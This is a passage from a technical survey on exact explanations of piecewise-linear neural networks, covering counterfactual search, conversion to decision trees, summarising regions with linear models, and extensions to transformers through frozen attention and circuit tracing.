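Among 20 people, the constraint removed only two or three outliers. Some remained because the constraint used one neighbour, while the test used a standard outlier detector with different settings. The detector is also an unreliable measure of realism, since it flagged up to 30% of the real records as outliers. On two credit data sets, neither version of the method produced any outliers, so the constraint only made the counterfactuals more distant.

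The gain in speed is clearer. An integer program for the whole network was still far from an optimum after 60 seconds on the smallest networks and failed on the larger ones. Tsiourvas and colleagues call their solutions near-optimal, with a gap of at most 2%, but this presumably applies to the regions they searched, because nobody had a useful lower bound for the whole network.

### Conformal constraints

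*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses data on the network's past mistakes. It builds on conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For each of a number of held-out cases whose true classes are known, the method measures how far the true class's score falls below the highest score among the other classes. This shortfall is negative if the network was right. The method then finds a value q that about 90% of the shortfalls don't exceed. For a new input, the set contains every class whose shortfall is at most q.

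CONFEX looks for the nearest input whose prediction set contains only the desired class. If q were 0.4 for the loan network, the set would exclude refusal only when the score was above 0.4, so the counterfactual would lie just beyond (1.39, 2.67). With two classes, the simplest version of CONFEX therefore adds a safety margin whose size is derived from data.

Points far from the data can satisfy that version, because scores there can be very high. Its 90% guarantee also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the held-out ones, which counterfactuals chosen by an optimiser are not.

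The improved version, CONFEX-Tree, divides the held-out cases into small boxes and calculates a separate q for each. A counterfactual must meet its box's requirement, and the method rejects any point too far from the box's centre. A single mixed-integer program includes both the decision network and the boxes.

The next table gives results for a network with 50 hidden units trained on California house prices. Distance is the total change over all features. Box widths are given as fractions of the typical distance between two data points. The true class of an invented input is unknown, so Bilkhoo and colleagues estimated coverage on real test cases. They chose these cases in the same way as counterfactuals and counted how often the set contained the true class.

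| Constraint | Distance | Accepted by outlier detector | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 69% | |
| One q, 90% | 0.03 | 68% | 71% |
| One q, 99% | 0.06 | 55% | 89% |
| Boxes of width 0.1, 90% | 0.12 | 83% | 94% |
| Boxes of width 0.05, 90% | 0.21 | 86% | 100% |
| Boxes of width 0.05, 99% | 1.39 | 0% | no suitable test cases |

With one q for all inputs, requiring more certainty made the counterfactuals less plausible, which shows the danger of relying on confidence. The boxes improved plausibility but made the change six to ten times as large. The results also depended heavily on the boxes' width. At a width of 0.2, coverage fell to 69%, no better than with one q. In the last row, every counterfactual was an outlier, possibly because the only boxes that met the stricter requirement contained unusual cases.

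The local constraints also made the counterfactuals less sensitive to small changes in the original input, but they helped less against noise in the counterfactual itself. When Bilkhoo and colleagues moved the counterfactuals at random, the constraints raised a stability score with a maximum of 1 only from 0.06 to 0.10. The test was severe, with movements of up to about 0.35 on features scaled from 0 to 1. CONFEX also needs held-out data and works only on problems small enough for integer programming.

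### Changing fewer features

A realistic counterfactual can still be impractical if it changes too many features. On the Lending Club data, PICE's nearest counterfactuals changed 64 features on average. Its sparse variant selects a few features in advance, fixes the others at the applicant's values and searches the resulting smaller network exactly. This reduced the number of changed features to 3, but the average distance rose from 0.0145 to 2.13. The variant found a counterfactual for only 86.8% of people, because no change in the selected features altered the decision for the rest.

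COGS, a competing method for sparse counterfactuals, did better overall. It changed 3.4 features on average, at a distance of 0.39, and succeeded for everyone. An exact search helps little if it starts with the wrong features. The loan applicant can get approved by changing only x2, at a distance barely greater than that of the nearest approval, but changing x1 alone requires a much larger move.

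The solver can itself choose which features to change. Tsiourvas and colleagues give each feature a binary variable that must equal 1 for the feature to change, and they limit how many of these variables can be 1. On one of the credit data sets, with 50 units per layer, a limit of two reduced the number of features changed from 16.5 to 2. The distance rose only from 0.52 to 0.63, and none of the counterfactuals were outliers. The data and networks differ from those in the PICE experiment, but letting the solver choose is preferable when the program is small enough to solve.

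### Explanation or adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Finding the smallest alteration is the same mathematical problem as finding the nearest counterfactual, so Villani and colleagues compared PICE with adversarial attacks. Bilkhoo and colleagues warn that counterfactuals chosen only for closeness often resemble adversarial examples.

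The Lending Club results show why this is a concern. If a change of 0.0145 is spread evenly over 64 features, each one moves by about 0.002 on the network's input scale. Changes that small probably don't make anyone more likely to repay a loan, so the counterfactual is nearly useless as advice to an applicant.

An exact counterfactual correctly describes the network even when the change it proposes is implausible. If a tiny change reverses a refusal, the decision was close to arbitrary, and an auditor needs to know that. A plausibility constraint could hide this by returning a larger, more sensible-looking change.

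An adversarial example also has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual only has to receive a different decision, which may be right or wrong. When an attack makes a network label a photograph of a retriever as a cat, the new label is wrong because the photograph still shows a retriever. Whether the lender should approve someone at (1.35, 2.55) depends on whether such people repay their loans, which a distance calculation can't determine. Plausibility constraints can't determine it either, because an ordinary application may benefit from a feature that the network rewards for no good reason.

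The constraints should therefore depend on the purpose. For an audit, the unconstrained nearest counterfactual and its distance are the most informative. An applicant who plans to act on the answer needs a plausible counterfactual with a stated safety radius, and should also learn how much farther away it is than the unconstrained one.

Each exact counterfactual also reveals a point on the network's decision boundary, so someone who collects enough of them may be able to reconstruct part of its decision rule.

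## Summarising the whole network as a tree or a few linear models

An explanation of one decision covers one region. An auditor may want an account of the whole network, which means collecting the formulas of all its regions, or enough of them, in a searchable or readable form. The loan network has seven regions but only four formulas, so a short table can describe it completely, though most trained networks need a much longer description.

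### How many regions there are

Each unit in the first hidden layer switches along a flat surface. With n units and d features, these surfaces cut the input space into at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n units. For 8 features and one hidden layer of 128 units, this upper bound is about 1.5 trillion.

The formula gives the exact number of regions only if the surfaces have no special arrangement, such as parallel surfaces or three lines through one point. Suppose three hidden units receive x1 − x2, x2 − x3 and x1 − x3, so that each unit's state depends on which of two features is larger. Two of the eight patterns are impossible because they would require x1 > x2 > x3 > x1 or the reverse. That leaves six regions, one for each ordering of the features.

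When there are many features and only some of the pairs have units, counting the regions is a graph problem. Each feature is a point, each compared pair is a line, and the number of regions is the number of ways to put an arrow on every line without the arrows forming a loop. Nobody knows a fast method for this, which illustrates the 2025 result of Stargalla and colleagues that exact counting is intractable even with one hidden layer. Listing the regions is no easier, since the best known method takes time proportional to their number, according to *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*.

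Regions that contain training records are easy to find, because running the network on each record gives the activation pattern that identifies its region. There can't be more of these regions than records. Sudjianto and colleagues counted them for four networks. The last column gives the share of these regions in which all training records have the same outcome, often because the region contains only one record.

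| Data | Features | Training records | Hidden units | Inhabited regions | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wave | 1 | 1,600 | 160 | 64 | not given |
| Two concentric circles | 2 | 1,600 | 160 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | about 405 | 40 | 155 | 52.9% |
| Home equity credit (FICO) | 35 | about 7,900 | 160 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

In the credit network, nearly every applicant has their own linear formula. A list of all 7,423 formulas, with 35 weights each, is nearly as long as the table of training applicants. Only about 130 of the regions contain both good and bad outcomes.

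Sudjianto and colleagues treat regions with a single record or a single class as a sign of overfitting and call the formulas in those regions unreliable. The counts don't fully justify this conclusion, because all regions share the same network weights and every training record therefore helps to determine the formula in each region. The credit network had almost one region per record, yet its AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) dropped only modestly, from 0.83 on training data to 0.80 on test data.

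One region's formula can't replace the others. In the circles network, the second-largest region held 60 records. Its formula had an AUC of 0.92 inside the region but 0.50, no better than guessing, on the whole training set.

### The network as a decision tree

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes/no tests and gives an answer at the end of each path, called a leaf. Ordinary trees test one feature at a time, such as whether income exceeds 50,000. A tree that reproduces a ReLU network exactly has to use tests that combine features.

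The tree has one level for each hidden unit, in the order the network computes them. Each level tests whether its unit is on. Once the path has fixed the states of all earlier layers, this test is a linear inequality. Each leaf holds a local linear model.

The loan network's tree first tests x1 > 0 for h1 and then x2 > 2 for h2. The test for u depends on the answers:

| Answers so far | Test for u | Score if yes | Score if no |
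|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 2 | none, u is always off | | −2.75 |
| x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 2 | x1 > 0.25 | x1 − 3 | −2.75 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 2 | x2 > 2.083 | 3·x2 − 9 | −2.75 |
| x1 > 0, x2 > 2 | x1 + 3·x2 > 6.25 | x1 + 3·x2 − 9 | −2.75 |

Only the last test combines the two features. In a typical trained network, even the first-layer tests combine all of them.

In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues published an exact method for converting fully connected ReLU classifiers into decision trees, along with a simpler approximate one. Aytekin extended the idea in 2022 to regression, convolutional networks and simple recurrent networks. Monke and colleagues object that the earlier work either lacks a practical implementation or leaves out details such as biases. Their theory covers all piecewise-linear activation functions. If a unit has more than two linear pieces, its test in the tree has more than two branches.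 Their software so far handles only fully connected networks.

### How RENTT builds the tree

A complete tree doubles in width with every ReLU, so 40 hidden units would give about a trillion leaves. RENTT avoids this by building only the branches that data reach:

1. Create the root, put all records in it and take the first layer's weights as the first tests.
2. Run the records through the first hidden layer and list the distinct activation patterns.
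3. Add a branch for each pattern on the list. Store the pattern, the records that have it, and the next layer's weights multiplied out for that pattern.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later hidden layer, extending the patterns by that layer's units.
5. Store the local linear model at each leaf. If the network ends in a sigmoid or softmax, apply it to the leaf's result.

Suppose the lender has four past applicants, at (1, 1.5), (4, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 1). Their first-layer patterns are 10, 10, 11 and 00, so RENTT creates three branches. The input to u is x1 − 0.25 in branch 10, x1 + 3·x2 − 6.25 in branch 11 and −0.25 in branch 00. The finished tree has three leaves, for regions 101, 111 and 000.

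Each level of the tree can have at most one branch per record, so the tree's size grows no faster than the number of records times the number of hidden units, however many regions the network has.

Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with the exact method of Nguyen and colleagues on three small classification data sets. They trained ten networks of each size and fitted a power law to the results for the larger ones:

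| | RENTT | Earlier exact method |
|---|---|---|
| Running time if the number of units doubles | 2.5 to 2.8 times as long | About 500,000 times as long |
| Memory if the number of units doubles | 3.2 to 3.7 times as much | About 400 times as much |
| Extrapolated time for 10,000 units | 3 to 30 minutes | About 6 × 10⁴⁹ years |
| Extrapolated memory for 10,000 units | 31 to 630 GB | At least 2 × 10²³ GB |

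Nobody ran either method at 10,000 units, and a workstation with 96 GB of memory could not have held the larger RENTT trees. The earlier method's running time grew as the 19th power of the number of units. A running time that doubles with every added unit looks like a 19th power at around 27 units, so the measurements probably captured a short stretch of exponential growth. If so, the earlier method built a nearly complete tree, and RENTT was faster mainly because it built only the branches that data reach.

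The records stored at each leaf show which formulas rest on few cases, where more training data might help. From these records, Monke and colleagues also found that some of the networks they trained used a single linear formula for all the data. One linear model can replace such a network on that data without any loss.

### Inputs that no branch covers

The tree built from four applicants has no branch for x1 ≤ 0 and x2 > 2. A new applicant at (−1, 3.5) therefore reaches no leaf, although the network gives a score of 1.5 and approves. A program that skips tests with only one stored branch would be worse, because it would send the applicant to the leaf for region 000 and wrongly refuse them.

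Monke and colleagues report that their trees and networks agree to within rounding on both training and test data. But they used the activation patterns from both sets to decide which branches to keep, so this agreement doesn't show how the tree would handle new cases. In Barua and colleagues' largest spam network, almost half of the regions that held test emails held no training emails, which suggests that missing branches can be common.

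The remedy is to add the missing branch when an input needs it. This requires keeping the original network, since the tree doesn't contain the weights for patterns that haven't come up before. Alternatively, removing only the branches that no input can reach gives a tree that matches the network everywhere, but building it takes more time and memory.

### Trees for checking controllers

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, took the second route. A controller is a network that repeatedly chooses an action, such as pushing a cart left or right. Their method keeps track of the set of inputs that can arrive at each node and applies three rules:

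- If some hidden unit could still be either on or off for these inputs, split on the first such unit.
- If all units are settled but more than one action could still have the highest score, split on the difference between two of those scores.
- If only one action is possible, make the node a leaf and store the action.

For the loan network, with approval and refusal as the actions, the rules produce nine tests and ten leaves. Three of the seven regions contain both decisions, so they need an extra split. Region 000 needs no test for u, because u can't switch on there. The resulting tree makes the same decision as the network for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. The paper calls it a soft decision tree because each node applies a sigmoid to a linear expression, but the node then compares the result with 0.5, which is the same as testing whether the expression is positive.

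Chang and colleagues prove that the number of nodes in the tree grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, but polynomial growth can still be fast. The known upper bound on the number of activation patterns is also polynomial in the width, and its exponent is the number of features times the number of hidden layers. With 2 features and 2 hidden layers the exponent is 4, and with 35 features and 4 layers it is 140. The method therefore suits controllers that receive only a few measurements.

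They tested it on two standard control problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. Using the tree made formal verification, which proves that a controller behaves as required, up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole. The network still runs the system and the tree is used only for verification, so the tree's length matters only as far as it slows verification down.

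### Rules that answer "why" and "why not"

One can extract rules from the tree on request instead of presenting the whole tree. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (May 2026) does this for control policies. To explain a decision, the method takes the inequalities of the input's region, adds the condition that the chosen class scores highest, and removes any redundant constraints. For the refused applicant at (1, 1.5), the rule is 0.25 ≤ x1 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ 2, and every applicant who satisfies it is refused.

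To explain why the network did not choose some other class, the method first checks whether that class occurs in the same region. If it does, the answer is the inequality that separates the two classes, which is x1 ≤ 3 in this example. If not, the method tries all patterns that differ in one unit, then in two, and so on, until it finds a region where the other class occurs. The answer is then the set of inequalities for the units that differ.

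Such an answer can mislead. For an applicant at (−1, 1), in region 000, switching any single unit leads to no approvals. The closest patterns that allow approval differ in two units, and one of them is 101, where h1 and u are on. The answer would be that x1 is not above 0.25, but an applicant who raised x1 to 1 would still be refused, because approval in that region also requires x1 to exceed 3. The explanation should include the new region's class inequality as well as the units that changed.

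The first kind of rule takes one linear program per hidden unit. The second kind requires a search through all conceivable patterns in the worst case. The rules are exact, but they get longer as the network grows, and each inequality may contain every feature. The paper offers the region's corner points as a shorter alternative, from which a reader can take the range of each feature. However, a region can have exponentially many corners, and the ranges alone describe a box that may be larger than the region. The paper presents no experiments and describes its explanations as "arguably not very satisfying" because of the number and complexity of the inequalities.

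### Comparing and merging formulas

Some exact statements about a whole network are short even when the list of formulas is long. If a feature's weight is zero or positive in every region, raising that feature never lowers the score, because the score is continuous and doesn't fall within any region. Both features of the loan network meet this condition. Sudjianto and colleagues look for such patterns by plotting the weights of many regions on one chart, with a vertical axis for each feature. They plot only inhabited regions, so a weight that is positive throughout the chart could still be negative in other regions.

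They also rank features by the sum of their squared weights across regions, counting each region in proportion to its number of records. Squaring prevents opposite slopes from cancelling. For y = |x|, with slopes of −1 and +1, a plain average would be 0, making the only feature appear irrelevant. In the tree built from four applicants, the sums are 3 for x1 and 9 for x2, although x2 has a nonzero weight for only one applicant.

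The next step is to reduce the number of formulas. Merging regions with the same formula loses no accuracy. The loan network's four constant regions combine into one with three conditions: x1 ≤ 0.25, x2 ≤ 2.083 and x1 + 3·x2 ≤ 6.25. The combined region is convex here, but merged regions are not always convex.

Aletheia, the toolkit by Sudjianto and colleagues, goes further by merging connected regions whose formulas are only similar and absorbing regions with a single record or a single class into larger neighbours. The resulting model no longer reproduces the network exactly, even if it predicts better. Sudjianto and colleagues say that merging sometimes improves predictions, which is plausible if the small regions reflect noise.

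The error introduced by merging regions depends on their formulas. If we merge the small triangle 110 into region 111 and use the formula x1 + 3·x2 − 9 for both, the score is wrong by at most 0.25 and no decision changes. If we also merge in region 101, the applicant at (4, 1) gets a score of −2 instead of 1 and is refused instead of approved. Anyone who merges regions should therefore report the largest change in score and the share of decisions that change, compared with the original network.

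Training a simpler network avoids this loss, because the formulas stay exact for the network the lender then uses. When Chu and colleagues required the weights to be sparse and non-negative, accuracy on coats and pullovers fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The drop is likely to vary with the task, so this result may not be typical.

### REALM: clustering patterns and refitting

Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, replace thousands of formulas with between 10 and 150. They start with a trained network, the teacher, and proceed in three stages:

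1. Train a student network with a single wide hidden layer to imitate the teacher's outputs as well as the true answers. A single layer produces far fewer regions than a deep network.
2. Cluster the student's activation patterns into a chosen number of groups. The distance between an input's pattern and a group's centre gives extra weight to units that are on.
3. Fit a new linear model to each group, with a penalty on large weights. If a group in a tabular data set has too few records, generate artificial ones and label them with the teacher.

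The prediction is a weighted average of the groups' linear models, but for most inputs one group has nearly all the weight. A separate linear classifier, the explanatory gate, learns to predict an input's group from its features, so a reader can see why the input belongs to that group.

Each stage loses some exactness. The student only approximates the teacher, and each refitted model replaces the many formulas the student used within the group. The table shows the effect on test data, measured by root mean square error (lower is better) for bike rentals and house prices and by AUC (higher is better) for forest cover.

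| Data | Teacher | Student | REALM | One linear model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals per hour | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 | 203.5 | 50 |
| California house prices | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 | 0.830 | 150 |
| Forest cover type | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.937 | 30 |

REALM's error is 59% higher than the teacher's for bike rentals and 18% higher for house prices. Nearly all of this increase comes from clustering and refitting, because the student is almost as accurate as the teacher. REALM is still much better than a single linear model, and Cheng and colleagues found it more accurate than earlier methods of the same kind on all three data sets.

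These figures compare predictions with the true outcomes. They don't show how often REALM and the teacher disagree about the same case, which someone explaining the teacher's decisions needs to know. REALM is more convincing as a replacement for the network than as an explanation of it. If the lender makes its decisions with REALM, the linear models are the actual rules, so explaining them explains the decisions exactly.

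A variant called REALM-EG simplifies this replacement by letting the explanatory gate choose the groups. After refitting, it performed about as well as the original version on six data sets, losing at most 1.6%. It did slightly better on house prices, where the gate had reproduced the original groups poorly (AUC 0.74). This suggests that accuracy on house prices doesn't depend much on grouping inputs by activation pattern.

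Accuracy on house prices and forest cover kept improving up to 200 groups, but Cheng and colleagues stopped at 150 for house prices and 30 for forest cover to keep the models readable. For bike rentals, 10 groups gave a lower average error (134.7) than the 50 in the table, though the results varied more between runs. More groups leave fewer records for fitting each model, so a small number is worth trying first.

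The penalty on weights did little to shorten the formulas. In the largest group, the linear model kept about 17 of 19 features for bike rentals, all 8 for house prices and all 54 for forest cover. The same feature can also have opposite effects in different groups. In one run, a soil type had a weight of −7.77 in one forest group and +7.76 in another, so readers need to know the group to interpret a weight.

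### Whether people can follow the result

The main objection to an exact tree is that it is as hard to read as the network. For example, the house-price network that Monke and colleagues converted has 8 features, hidden layers of 8 and 4 units, and 113 weights and biases in total. A single path through its tree has up to 12 tests and ends in a formula. The tests and the formula each have 8 weights and a constant, so one decision can involve up to 117 numbers, slightly more than the entire network. The complete tree would have up to 4,096 such paths.

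The order of the tests doesn't help the reader either. Algorithms that learn ordinary trees from data usually put the most informative test at the top, but here the first test is for whichever unit happens to come first. Swapping h1 and h2 in the loan network would change the tree but none of the decisions.

Monke and colleagues concede that their trees are too complex to understand and reduce them to feature importance scores. Using the trees to compute explanations is reasonable, but the scores leave out the conditions under which each formula applies.

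Some networks have an exact description that is shorter than their tree. The loan network approves an applicant if and only if at least one of these conditions holds: x1 > 3, x2 > 3 or x1 + 3·x2 > 9. These three conditions replace nine tests because all the weights after the first layer are positive, which makes the set of refused applicants convex. When those weights have mixed signs, there is usually no such shorter description, but a program can still check whether neighbouring leaves with the same decision combine into a simpler shape.

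Counting the tests and weights in an explanation measures its length, but a short explanation can still confuse readers. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* distinguishes how well an explanation accounts for an event from how satisfying people find it, and calls for feedback from users and regulators. Monke and colleagues note that many papers on explanation methods contain no user study, and they propose one for RENTT. Cheng and colleagues describe REALM's image groups as human-readable because they could see shared writing styles or viewpoints in them. This was their own judgement, and recognising what a group of images has in common is easier than predicting what the model will do with a new image.

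A lender can test a summary by giving it to the people who will use it, along with new applications, and asking them to predict each decision and the effect of a specified change. A second group makes the same predictions without the summary, as a baseline. The lender should score the answers against the original network, so that the result reflects both the readers' mistakes and the errors introduced by simplification.

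## Transformers and other networks that are not piecewise linear

Every method so far relies on regions with flat boundaries, which current language models don't have. These models are transformers. They split a text into tokens (words or parts of words), turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and pass the lists through many layers to predict the next token. Three of the operations in this process are curved.

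Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token as linear functions of the token's current vector. It multiplies each token's query by the keys of the tokens it can attend to, uses a softmax to turn the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with these weights. Even without the softmax, the output would contain products of queries, keys and values, which all depend on the input, and dividing the input space into pieces doesn't make such a product linear.

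Normalisation divides a token's numbers by their overall size. Unlike batch normalisation at inference, it computes the divisor afresh from each input.

The activation functions are also smooth. Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z), for example, bends gradually from almost 0 for very negative z to almost z for large z. It has no switching point, so there is no activation pattern to record. Using ReLU instead would solve this problem but not the other two.

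### Replacing curves with straight pieces

If smooth activation functions are the only obstacle, we can replace each curve with short straight pieces that join points on it, and apply the exact methods to the resulting network. A piece that spans an input interval of width h differs from the curve by at most M·h²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. For Swish, M is 0.5, so the error is at most h²/16.

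Suppose the lender's network used Swish instead of ReLU, and we approximate Swish with linear pieces. If the approximation adds an error of at most ε at each unit, the errors in h1 and h2 change the input to u by at most ε + 3ε = 4ε. Swish is never steeper than 1.1, so the score's error is at most 1.1·4ε + ε = 5.4ε. The table uses pieces of equal width between −10 and 10 and one long piece on each side.

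| Width of a piece | Pieces per unit | Largest error per unit | Largest error in the score | Conceivable patterns of the three units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.0625 | 0.34 | 10,648 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 0.0156 | 0.084 | 74,088 |
| 0.1 | 202 | 0.0006 | 0.0034 | 8.2 million |

ReLU gave only eight conceivable patterns. Because of this growth, Monke and colleagues leave out the final softmax when they convert a network to a decision tree.

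The error limit makes it possible to prove facts about the original network. The Swish network gives the applicant at (1, 1.5) a score of −2.79. Even the coarsest approximation must therefore give a score below −2.4, which is far enough from 0 to prove that the original network refuses the applicant.

We can bound the distance to the nearest counterfactual by solving the approximate problem twice. The original network is certain to approve the nearest point with an approximate score of at least 0.34. No approved point can be closer than the nearest point with an approximate score of at least −0.34. The true distance lies between these two points' distances, and using narrower pieces brings the bounds closer together.

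However, the boundary distance loses its meaning, because it reflects how finely we divide the curve into pieces. Between −10 and 10, a unit's input is never more than half a piece's width from the nearest switching point, so the distance shrinks as the approximation improves.

Attention can in principle be approximated in the same way, because a product can be written as a difference of squares: xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. If x and y lie between −10 and 10, pieces of width 0.1 keep the error in the product below 0.001, but each of the two squares needs 400 pieces. An attention head that compares vectors of 128 numbers needs 128 such products for every pair of tokens, not counting the softmax and later layers. The resulting program for a full language model would be too large for any solver.

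### Freezing the curved parts at one input

Another approach builds a linear map that reproduces the model's output exactly for one input, but not necessarily for neighbouring inputs. Swish multiplies z by a gate, sigmoid(z). Attention multiplies the values by weights, and normalisation divides a token's numbers by their size. If we run the model once on the input and then treat the gates, attention weights and divisors as constants, only linear operations remain, and multiplying them out gives the map.

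For a ReLU, the gate is 1 or 0, which is also the slope, so freezing it gives the local linear model. For a smooth function, the frozen gate and the slope differ. At z = −2, they even have opposite signs:

- Frozen map, 0.119·z: the output is −0.238 and the slope is **0.119**.
- Swish itself: the output is −0.238 and the slope is **−0.091**.

Raising z slightly therefore lowers Swish's output, although the frozen map predicts a rise. More generally, according to Armenta, the ratio of a unit's output to its input reproduces the network's output for any activation function, but it matches the gradient only if the slope is locally constant, as it is for ReLU.

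The frozen map and the gradient can give different explanations. In the Swish version of the lender's network, the frozen map for the applicant at (1, 1.5) has weights of 0.35 for x1 and 0.54 for x2, while the gradient is 0.42 for x1 and 0.36 for x2. The frozen map gives x2 the larger weight, but a small increase in x1 would raise the score more than an equal increase in x2.

The frozen map also depends on which factor we freeze. Take the product a·b at a = 2 and b = 3. Freezing a gives 2·b and attributes the whole output of 6 to b, while freezing b gives 3·a and attributes it all to a. Both maps reproduce the output exactly, so we can't tell from the match which explanation is right.

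### Golden's linear maps of language models

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed frozen maps for open language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The software marks the gates, attention weights and divisors as constants, which doesn't change the model's output, and then computes the derivatives to get one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the vector from which the model predicts the next token. This sum has no intercept, so the method requires a model whose linear layers have no biases, as is the case for many open models.

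The relative error was about 10⁻³ at 16-bit precision and 10⁻⁶ at 32-bit. In the revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, it was below 10⁻¹³ at 64-bit. An error that shrinks this way as precision increases comes from rounding, so the claim that the map reproduces the output is well supported. The largest model in the 64-bit tests had 14 billion parameters, and the largest in the earlier tests was a compressed model with 70 billion.

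Golden also multiplied the ordinary derivatives by the embeddings and found that the result was far from the output. The same calculation fails for the original loan network because it leaves out the intercept. The derivatives still correctly describe the effect of a small change, which the frozen map generally doesn't.

The map does not hold in a neighbourhood of the input, although "locally linear" in the first version's title suggests that it does. Golden writes in the same paper that the map will be "extremely different" a short distance away, and in the revised version he calls the model "pointwise" linear instead. For example, if we double all the numbers that enter a normalisation layer, its true output stays the same, but the frozen map's output doubles.

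Golden replies that a neighbourhood matters less for language models, since real inputs are sequences of tokens and the points between two embeddings don't correspond to any text. This is a fair defence if the aim is to describe one prediction, but the frozen map can't be used to work out what would happen if a word were different, because replacing a token moves the input far enough that the map no longer applies.

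The maps are also too large to read. Each embedding in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 numbers, so the matrices for an eight-token prompt contain about 75 million numbers, which took around 10 seconds to compute. Golden summarises each matrix by its leading singular vectors, the input and output directions that account for most of its effect, and looks up the tokens closest to them. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the model predicted "most". The leading output directions were closest to words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions to "bridge" and "Marin".

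A few directions often dominated, which makes such summaries less arbitrary. In a pilot test, Golden also took the matrices for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer and mixed their effect into other prompts. A model completing "Here is a painting of the" then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrices contain information about the concept that is useful beyond the original prompt. However, the paper shows only three such examples, and they don't establish a range in which the map is accurate.

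### Frozen attention in Anthropic's attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic use freezing as one step in a larger method meant to trace how a language model arrives at its answer through concepts that people can recognise.

Between its attention layers, a transformer has small ordinary networks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). The researchers train a substitute for these MLPs, built from a large number of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. For a given prompt, they then build a "local replacement model" in three steps:

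1. Replace the MLPs with the features.
2. Freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values in the original model.
3. Add a constant wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, so that the difference disappears.

The third step guarantees that the replacement model's output matches the original's exactly, however poor the features are. A better test is to leave out the corrections and the freezing. With the largest set of features for an 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token then matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with high confidence.

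Only the thresholds remain nonlinear in the local replacement model. As long as the same features stay active, each feature's input is a linear function of the earlier features. Each contribution in the model's graph of influences is an earlier feature's value times its weight. We could also compute how far a feature is from its threshold, but that distance would describe the replacement, and the original model may behave differently after the same change. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the two models to a function and its Taylor approximation, which agree at one point and diverge farther from it. They therefore change features and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. The responses mostly matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

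Freezing attention also leaves out part of the explanation. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the three letters could be traced in the graph to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" had almost no influence. The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which their graph omits. The loan applicant's formula similarly gives x2 zero weight, but the region's inequalities show how x2 matters, whereas a frozen map has no inequalities.

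Holding attention weights fixed can make predictions inaccurate when the input changes. Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token with value 10 and 0.1 to a token with value 2, for an output of 9.2. If we replace the first token with one whose value is 11, the map with frozen weights predicts 10.1. But the new token also has a different key, which can change the weights. If they shift to 0.5 each, the actual output is 6.5.

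In a follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain the attention weights through pairs of features and add this information to the graphs. With the divisors frozen, the score before the softmax is a product of two linear functions, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features. This supplies much of the missing explanation for one prompt, but it doesn't create a region in which the explanation holds.

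### Exact regions inside the model

If a transformer's MLPs use ReLU, each MLP is a piecewise-linear function of the vector that enters it, so all the earlier methods work within the MLP. We can extract the linear formula that applies to that vector, find the region that contains it and compute its distance to the nearest boundary.

The results describe hidden values instead of text. A counterfactual might require raising the 1,204th hidden value by 0.3, and there may be no text that produces the resulting vector. If normalisation comes just before the block, it fixes the vector's size, so many nearby vectors can never occur. The boundary distance is still a valid lower bound, but the nearest boundary point that the model can reach may be farther away.

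*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses these distances to study "massive activations", a few hidden values in a transformer, often fewer than ten, that can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. It argues that these values keep the other units away from their switching points.

The reason is simple for one layer. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.6 on the large value, its other weights have a combined length of 0.8, and its bias is 0.5. If the other values have a combined length less than a tenth of the large one, they can cancel at most 0.08 times the large value. Once the large value exceeds (10 + 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.08), or about 20, the vector is more than 10 away from this unit's boundary.

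The paper proves this for all units in a layer at once, provided each has enough weight on the large value. The guarantee fails if even one unit has almost none. The guarantee for a whole network is weaker, because the required size can grow exponentially with depth. For example, if the largest norm of any layer's weight matrix is 1, the distance term for the twelfth layer is 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as large as for the first. The theory also assumes ReLU and leaves out attention and normalisation.

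The experiments cover more types of network, including a fully connected network with skip connections, the convolutional network ResNet18, two vision transformers, a small GPT trained on Shakespeare and the Pythia language models. To estimate how many boundaries are nearby, the researchers place a small frame of points around an input, pass it through the network and count the units whose input changes sign between points. During training, this count fell as the massive activations grew, and the networks became harder to fool with small input changes. In Pythia 1.4B, all three changes happened at about the same time.

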